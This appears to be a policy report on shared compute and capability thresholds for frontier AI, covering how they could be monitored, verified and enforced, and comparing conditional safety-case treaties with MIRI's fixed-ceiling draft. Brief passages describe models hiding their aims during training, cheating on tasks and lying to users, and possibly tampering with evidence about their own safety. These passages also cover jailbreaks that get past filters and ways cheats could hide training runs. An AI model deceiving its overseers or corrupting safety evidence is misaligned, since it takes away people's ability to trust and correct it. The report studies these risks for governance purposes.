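# Shared safety thresholds and international monitoring for advanced AI

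## What a shared threshold with monitoring is meant to do

A shared safety threshold for advanced AI is a line that rival developers and their governments agree not to cross, or to cross only on stated conditions. Each party lets the others check that it is keeping the agreement, and all commit to act against any party that breaks it. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force. Researchers, company heads and some governments have proposed versions of one, most of them aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The proposals are meant to prevent large dangers, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or AI that its makers can no longer control.

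### Why careful developers race anyway

Suppose two companies are close to building very powerful AI, and both would like to go slowly. Company A worries that if it spends an extra year on testing, Company B will get there first and take less care. Company B has the same worry about Company A, so both hurry, though neither wants to. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared this to a race across mined ground where a single mine could endanger every runner. A runner who goes too fast may set off a mine, but one who goes too slowly lets someone more reckless take the lead.

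States face the same problem. A government that limits its own AI while a rival carries on may end up at a strategic disadvantage without being any safer, because the dangerous system gets built in another country anyway. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect states to refuse limits unless they can check on each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Their statement is good evidence that people in the industry feel this pressure, but much weaker evidence that their employers would accept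 any particular threshold.

A shared threshold with monitoring is meant to assure each competitor in the AI race that its rivals are holding back, which it cannot otherwise be sure of. The argument is that a party with this assurance can safely hold back too, though whether keeping the agreement would be in its interest is contested in game theory.

### Training, FLOP and chips

Most proposals set the threshold somewhere in training, the automated process that shapes a frontier model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give a model a particular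 goal, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. An inspector therefore can't find the dangerous part of a model by examining its weights, and has to go by what went into the model or what the finished model does.

What goes in, besides data, is a huge amount of arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of them:

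total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually reached × seconds

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is Nvidia's H100, and other chips are counted in "H100-equivalents". *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Real training never reaches a chip's peak speed. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, a single H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about two months.

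A developer who wants a bigger training run can train for longer or use more chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in the size of runs since 2018, but there is a limit to how long anyone will wait for a model, so developers also need more chips. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need industrial cooling, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The supply chain is also narrow. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced processors. Many proposals start from computing power mainly because few inputs to a dangerous technology are as bulky or as easy to count as these chips.

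The numbers become outdated quickly, though. Training runs for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

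### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A *compute threshold* is a line set by the amount of calculation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A threshold can also apply to the size of a computing cluster. One proposal would forbid any cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated speed.

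A *capability threshold* depends on what a model can do in tests. A model might cross one by enabling people with no training in biology to make a biological weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested a randomised controlled trial as a convincing test of whether non-experts could do this.

A *risk threshold* is a limit based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the standard example from nuclear power, the American regulator's goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A risk threshold for AI might cap the yearly probability of a catastrophe above a certain size, and someone would then have to estimate that probability.

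Designers often combine the three kinds of threshold. The FLOP count is the first filter because a regulator can calculate it before anyone tests the model. Models above the FLOP threshold then undergo capability tests, and the developer may have to argue from the results that the remaining risk is low enough. Each kind of threshold has its own flaws, and researchers disagree about how well combining them corrects those flaws.

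### The five parts of a scheme

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into rules, an institution and technical checks. A slightly finer division makes proposals easier to compare. Any scheme needs a threshold, a way to measure it, someone to monitor compliance, a consequence for crossing the threshold, and a rule for changing or removing it.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Several proposals set more than one threshold. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and anything larger is forbidden. Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit those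 above 2.5 × 10²⁵ entirely.

Even a FLOP count needs an agreed rule for which computing to include. Developers keep improving a model after the main training run, and models now use substantial computing to answer questions. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether to count the computing used for either. Capability is harder to measure because rewording a test question can substantially change the score. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

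Two models for who does the monitoring come from nuclear history. An independent agency can send inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does, or rivals can monitor each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of national AI safety institutes. Whoever does the monitoring has to look well beyond the famous companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most computing capacity together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

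The consequence can range from an order to pause one model until its developer fixes a problem to sanctions, visa bans and, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, disruption of the offending project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two settings. In one, a violator mainly loses its reputation, as with most treaties. In the other, the parties jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The hardware for this has so far only been proposed.

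As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing, so a computing threshold that guards against a given danger has to come down over time. Progress in safety, however, is a reason to raise the threshold or abolish it. A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but other researchers think a review every couple of months would better match the pace of progress.

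Finke separates a *relaxation condition*, which triggers an increase in the limit, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement. Finke reviewed a set of past treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly had rules for states that want to leave early. Finke suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to give the parties time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

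### One violation, from first sign to response

Arms-control specialists divide the work of catching a cheat into monitoring, verification and enforcement, though people often call all of it "verification".

If two states agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one of them could still secretly install 10,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse. At half their rated speed, those chips would pass the limit in about 28 hours. The other state would have almost no chance of noticing the run while it happened, so it would have to detect the warehouse instead.

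*Monitoring* is the collection of information. For example, a satellite picture might show an array of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres, when hardly any commercial buildings of that size have one. Electricity records might show a constant load of 10 megawatts, or an engineer might call a whistleblower line. Such information is suggestive, but it does not yet establish a violation, and a cryptocurrency mine can produce the same electricity record.

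*Verification* is the judgement on whether a party has kept its commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines it as something one country does to assess another, and Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, adds that the judgement is political. In the imagined case, the suspicious state raises the matter in a joint commission. Its rival replies that the warehouse only runs existing models for customers, which the agreement allows. Inspectors ask to see it. If they are let in, they may report an "ambiguity", but by the custom Ifft describes, they leave it to governments, which may have evidence the inspectors never saw, to decide whether to call it a "violation". If the rival refuses, the others can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

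*Enforcement* is what the other parties do next, and they may have little time. The *breakout time* is the time between the first forbidden step and a decisive result, and a correct verdict that comes after it has run out is of little use. American and Soviet negotiators, who never expected to catch every violation, wanted to detect militarily significant ones early enough to offset them, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*.

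Cold War disputes over treaty compliance could take years to resolve. In the early 1980s the United States spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. It raised the matter in the treaty's commission in 1983. The Soviet Union answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and it admitted the violation and returned to compliance only years later. Podvig and Woolf think the radar had little military value, so the delay did no great harm. A similar delay in resolving a dispute over a hidden training run might do more.

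### From a company post to draft treaties

Karnofsky's 2022 essay already sketched the sequence, in which companies commit themselves to tests for dangerous systems, the practice spreads, and governments eventually write it into regulation and enforceable treaties. Five months later, OpenAI, one of the companies racing to build advanced AI, published a proposal of its own. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model. Tracking computing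 power and energy use would make this workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

They also said that models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and that each country, not the authority, would decide questions such as what an AI may say. They separately suggested a cap on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. But the three opposed any attempt to stop superintelligence altogether, which they wrote would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. The post gave no figure for the threshold, no procedure for changing it and no penalty for a state that refused inspection.

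Later proposals have filled in many of those gaps. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and proposed their own treaty, and the draft by Scher and colleagues includes full legal text. Company and political leaders have also taken up the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that it makes sense now. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at a global arrangement, and insists that pacing does not mean halting. The same month, 22 political leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking UN members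 to explore an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

There are two main designs for a shared threshold. In the conditional design, a developer may cross the threshold once it has shown that its system is safe enough, typically with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Under a fixed ceiling, nobody may cross the threshold until the parties agree to lift it. Advocates of a fixed ceiling argue for it on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to show that such a system is safe enough.

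There are three main arguments against relying on a shared threshold or on monitoring. Some critics argue that a threshold would not be enough even if everyone respected it, because better methods make dangerous capabilities achievable below it and the problem of making powerful AI safe would remain. Others distrust rival states and favour a national lead and deterrence. In *2028* (2026), for example, Anthropic calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. A third group worries about who would do the enforcing. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without guardrails could centralise information and power, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the leading company set the pace of AI development for everyone.

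## The case for allowing powerful systems only with proof of safety

The conditional design lets a developer cross the threshold once it has shown that its system is safe enough. Its supporters disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some are very worried. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by AI with aims nobody intended at between 10 and 90 per cent if very powerful systems arrive soon. Karnofsky still spent much of that year promoting conditions on development rather than an immediate halt.

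### Why cautious developers would keep building

Karnofsky compares AI development to a race across a minefield where the mines are hard to see. When developers train a system to stop behaving badly, they may instead teach it to hide what it would do if nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety.

Karnofsky hopes that cautious companies and governments will together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones, which they could not do if the cautious ones all stopped work. A safe, powerful system could also find security holes before a dangerous system exploited them, speed up safety research, or watch for secret projects. Karnofsky therefore wants cautious developers to hold a system back until they are confident it is safe, and then release it quickly.

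This plan combines standards and monitoring with other remedies, including safety research and deals between competitors. Karnofsky has sketched what a first, imperfect standard might look like. If tests suggest that a model could copy itself and keep running on the internet without human help, its developer could not release it or train a much larger one without giving strong assurances about security and the model's aims. Outside experts would test the security by trying to break in. The developer would publish its reasons for believing the model has no dangerous aims and invite public comment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives such rules a general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y ready, and must delay the model if it doesn't.

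A company that keeps such a rule alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitment if a rival that has made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit it to following the recommendations alone. The company makes the common argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, led the change.

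This is fairly good evidence that even a company that talks a great deal about the danger won't keep to a burdensome safety limit alone. It is weaker evidence that the company would keep to the limit if everyone else did, although Anthropic has made some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are doing the same. Karnofsky now also doubts part of the original picture, arguing in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the race isn't a coordination failure. Karnofsky thinks most of the people pushing AI forward don't share the fear. Hearing that their rivals will slow down gives them little reason to do the same, so a shared threshold would need enforcement as well as assurance that others will comply.

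### A treaty built around safety institutes

Under the conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes, rather than developers, would set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to count the operations. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The treaty doesn't specify a figure. Under other proposals, international oversight would start at 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) or 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing as the higher figure, so either threshold would cover today's largest models and many smaller ones.

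Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit. In the first, institutes or other public bodies would test the model repeatedly during development, with much more access than an ordinary user has. With the fullest access, they could inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it to see what it might do if someone else modified it.

The second audit covers security, because a thief who copies the weights can remove a model's safety filters. The third covers governance: how the company assesses risks, what it would do in an emergency, and whether its staff put safety first. The IAEA checks the last of these at nuclear plants by visiting, reading the procedures and interviewing employees. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, which involve fewer secrets.

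If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty would have to make sure development paused. Scholefield and colleagues want the rules to cover military models too. Several other proposals would let a joint international laboratory work above the threshold, but this one makes no such exception.

The institutes would also have to accept one another's results, since a country might not let foreign officials examine the inside of its best models. The British and American institutes set a small precedent by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China, and a joint test by two allies is weak evidence of whether the United States would accept a Chinese institute's results. In early 2025, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar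 work between them.

### Certifying states instead of companies

An inspector who learns enough to judge a frontier model may also learn how to build one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of sending inspectors into the leading companies. The organization would check that a country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them, and the country's own regulator would regulate the companies.

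The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to others. If a country falls short of the standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. A country that wants its planes to land in the biggest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

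Trager and colleagues suggest that, to keep its own certificate, a country should have to refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Governments normally need political will to punish a violator, but under this condition punishment would be automatic unless they had the will to change the rules. The lost trade might still not outweigh the gains from cheating.

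To earn a certificate, a state might have to license companies that train large models, models trained above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would not be allowed to serve unlicensed companies or projects. The two example figures are roughly consistent, since 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a few weeks. A small country without its own regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies.

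Trager and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with their scheme. It leaves out military AI, which they expect to take much longer to regulate. Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. The great powers all want aviation safety, but their interests in AI regulation diverge, and if one large market left the agreement, others might follow. The comparison with aviation is weakest on this last point. The United States loses little by turning away a small country's airline, but almost any country would suffer if it had to refuse every product made with American or Chinese AI.

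### Early warnings and safety cases

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and Western countries, so their statements give some idea of what experts on both sides can agree on. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for states to agree on model registration, incident reporting, and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off a planned response. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that each country adopted these measures. It could eventually make market access depend on compliance, much as in the certification scheme.

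The scientists also want *early-warning thresholds*, set at levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to something unacceptable. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case before release, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training. IDAIS wants the safety case to include a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

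The Centre for Future Generations suggests some starting points in *AI risk thresholds*. A model would count as particularly risky if it could help someone synthesise a biological agent, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. These criteria would be combined with a limit on training compute. Governments would begin with expert judgement, as they have for radiation and food safety, and put numbers on the thresholds where they could.

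Developers have to prove different things as their models improve. The easiest safety case is that a model can't do the dangerous thing. Britain's institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template of this kind for cyberattacks. Once a model can do it, the developer has to argue that users can't get past the safeguards, that thieves can't take the weights, and that the model won't cause the harm by itself. Anthropic points out that by the time models can automate AI research, they may have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and a model with bad aims could have tampered with it. The main doubt about the whole design is whether anyone can write a convincing case for such a model.

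### One model, from registration to a verdict

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4. No single proposal contains every step below, but the proposals combined would work roughly as follows.

The company registers the planned run with its national regulator and describes the training method, the data and the chips. The regulator decides whether to license the run. The data centre's operator must see the licence before renting chips to the company, and reports how much computing power the company uses.

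A third of the way through training, the national safety institute tests a saved copy of the model. It finds that the model can guide a biology student through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. This crosses an early-warning threshold, so the institute tells the company to stop training until it has submitted a safety case.

The company can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, so it argues that its filters block such requests and that nobody can steal the weights. A private auditor checks the security and finds that too many employees can copy the weights. The company restricts their access. A panel of independent experts then tries to break the filters and reports to the institute, which makes the decision.

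If the institute approves, training resumes, with more tests along the way. Other countries may admit the finished model without repeating the work, as CFG proposes for models that a trusted regulator has found to be low-risk. After release, the developer and the regulator monitor for incidents, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone runs it under conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

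If the institute refuses, the company has to fix the problem or give up the model, and the government uses its legal powers to enforce the pause. If the government lets the company carry on anyway, the international organisation decides whether to withdraw the country's certificate. If it does, other governments close their markets to the country's AI products and stop selling it chips.

In this version, the developer's home country makes every decision about the model itself, and foreigners judge only how well that country regulates. This protects secrets, but it leaves the decisions to a government that may badly want its own company to win.

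### Why more states might accept it

The best argument for the conditional design is that people can accept it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Karnofsky describes three groups who would oppose an immediate pause. Some think the dangers are far-fetched. Others think the dangers are real but that safety work will keep up, partly because researchers learn more from stronger models. A third group thinks the risk is fairly small and cares more about keeping the United States ahead. All three could agree that a developer should stop if its model proved able to do certain things and the developer lacked adequate protections. Those who expect no danger would also expect the rule to place little burden on them.

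The same reasoning applies to states. They could keep using AI for medicine, science and business, and developing countries would get access to a regulated market without paying for their own full inspectorate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly warns that a slowdown could delay new cures and economic growth. It would therefore set thresholds for automated AI research and give companies incentives to redirect resources only after they had passed one.

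There is little evidence yet that this broad appeal leads to binding rules. In the discussion under his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky concedes that political will to slow AI as needed has fallen well short of what many people hoped. One defender of such policies writes there that they always depended on becoming regulation, and that this now looks extremely unlikely. However, Karnofsky sees even less political will for an immediate pause, so the conditional design may still win support more easily.

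### When the standard is too weak

A weak standard could be worse than none, because it would give the developer of a dangerous model an official approval to point to. In 2023, Karnofsky took seriously the worry that governments might copy companies' own rules into law and stop there, or end a pause because of protections that looked good but weren't sufficient. Karnofsky answered that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules, which would serve as a minimum. Karnofsky has also argued that even a standard companies can partly evade gives them reasons to move more carefully.

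That is a reasonable defence of a voluntary standard when the alternative is no standard. It is less convincing for a treaty, under which an approval would decide whether a model may go ahead. Critics in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion add that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. A treaty would at least prevent a company from doing that on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another problem that a treaty could address. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high capability threshold would have brought very expensive duties or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. If a FLOP count triggers the first tests and a public institute runs them, the company no longer decides when its duties begin.

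An outside judge still needs to know what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it may be most of the time. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

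The conditional treaty is ambiguous about a model whose safety is in doubt. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that they should refuse a doubtful one. But they call for a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it may go ahead. Which rule applies probably matters more than the exact FLOP figure. If doubtful models may proceed, the treaty will allow some of what it was meant to stop. If they may not, it could work much like a ban for as long as the science stays immature, and some of the states that joined to keep building would have less reason to stay. If everyone shared the same fears, Karnofsky would choose a pause of the stricter kind. Developers would take a small step forward only when the risk of catastrophe was clearly negligible, then stop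 again, and the process might take decades.

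## The case for a fixed ceiling on AI training

A fixed ceiling bars developers from training any model above a set limit, so nobody has to decide what to do about a model whose safety is in doubt. The most detailed proposal for one is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

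Others have made similar proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil that would also ban systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence. MIRI's draft is worth a closer look mainly because it gives numbers, deadlines and penalties that a reader can check against one another.

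### Why MIRI won't accept a safety case yet

Scher and colleagues reject the conditional design because they think no regulator could tell a sound safety case from an unsound one. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," they write, and they say this applies to any international standards body. Developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still word a request so that a model produces what its developer tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. These failures are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably give a model the aims its developer wanted, but weaker evidence that no safety case could succeed for a model slightly stronger than today's, which is the kind of step supporters of the conditional design want to allow.

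Testing may also come too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that limiting capability would be better than limiting computing. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. They can estimate from the FLOP count how well a model will predict text, but nobody knows how to predict from that whether it could, for example, do AI research unaided. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake.

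How strictly to limit AI training depends on how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and note that the nuclear industry guards against far smaller risks. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects clear warnings before a catastrophe, could accept everything MIRI says about uncertainty and still prefer to keep building and testing.

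MIRI might eventually accept proof of safety. Governments might lift the ceiling once safety researchers had a record of solving such problems over many years and broadly agreed on which methods work. If all goes well, further development might then go ahead in a single project under global monitoring, which would resemble the conditional design.

However, researchers may need stronger models to get that far. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research and capability research are almost inseparable. Before GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. Under MIRI's draft, they could still study every model that predates the agreement, and the authorities could permit larger runs for safety evaluations. But they would mostly be studying models that aren't yet dangerous, and what works on those may fail on stronger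 ones.

### What developers could still do

Training runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Before any run between that threshold and the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to give its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP count to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if its staff saw worrying abilities in a saved copy of the model. It could also make exceptions to the ceiling for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

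The draft sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on *post-training*, the further training after a model's main run, for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. No government could recall those, so the draft lets people keep using them and forbids only large modifications.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below recent training runs. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI didn't think the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit below them because methods will have improved by the time any agreement takes effect and because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence needs.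 It calls the choice a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

Governments would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, they would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into registered facilities open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, though owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the facility. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

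### How the numbers fit together

An H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training makes use of 40 per cent of that, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the largest unregistered cluster does sixteen times as many:

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about 5 years

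The owner of such a cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in under three weeks, but would have to run it continuously for five years to break the ban, and AI chips typically last only a few years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume slightly more efficient use of the chips and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Even two years would be far longer than any known training run. To break the ban sooner, the owner would need more chips and would then have to register them.

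The 10²⁴ FLOP training ceiling and the 16-chip registration threshold must be set together. If governments registered only clusters above 1,000 chips, an unregistered owner could exceed the ceiling in about a month. If they raised the ceiling to 10²⁶ FLOP but kept the 16-chip threshold, an unregistered owner would need about 500 years to exceed it, and inspectors would be looking for clusters far too small to matter.

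The same calculation explains the order in which the draft's appendix brings clusters under monitoring:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip | Time at about 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | Monitoring planned by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

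At the faster speed, inspectors would reach clusters of each size at about the time their owners could first finish a forbidden run. The last row seems inconsistent with the main text's 120-day deadline, so the appendix implies that governments would miss it for the smallest clusters. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't find clusters of 16 chips reliably.

The numbers fit less well for post-training. Sixteen chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower speed and in ten weeks at the faster one. Someone could therefore make a forbidden modification to an older model on a cluster that nobody has to register, if the model fit in the chips' memory.

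A cheat could also split a large run among many small clusters. The draft forbids this, but an owner caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of a larger run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such runs and adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cheat's costs and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly argues that regulators can't assume every frontier run will need a large data centre, so they need rules designed to catch distributed runs. MIRI had to fix its definition within five months of publication, so a real agreement would probably need frequent fixes.

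### From a question to an airstrike

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer wasn't good enough, the first country could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order. If a violation were discovered, the coalition's Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

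These actions can go as far as war. Except in emergencies, countries would start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb them. A country that attacked in any of these ways would have to announce its target and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove the developer's intent.

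Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that states sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in China or the United States, both of which have nuclear weapons.

The procedure is also weakest against the United States and China, the two countries where it matters most. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and its decisions would need both, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 that could order inspections by majority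 vote. MIRI now prefers a council of two partly because it expects both powers to insist on doing their own checking. Each country would then rely mainly on its own spies and the threat of acting alone to restrain the other.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment as it left. The other members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

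### Starting with two countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China and the United States both paused but did nothing about other countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In a post dated 25 November 2025, MIRI nevertheless argues that the agreement could work without every country joining, because the coalition would control the supply of chips.

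For this, the United States and China would need the countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward for it to sign an agreement, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea matters too, because two of the three companies that dominate the market for the fast memory used in AI chips are Korean.

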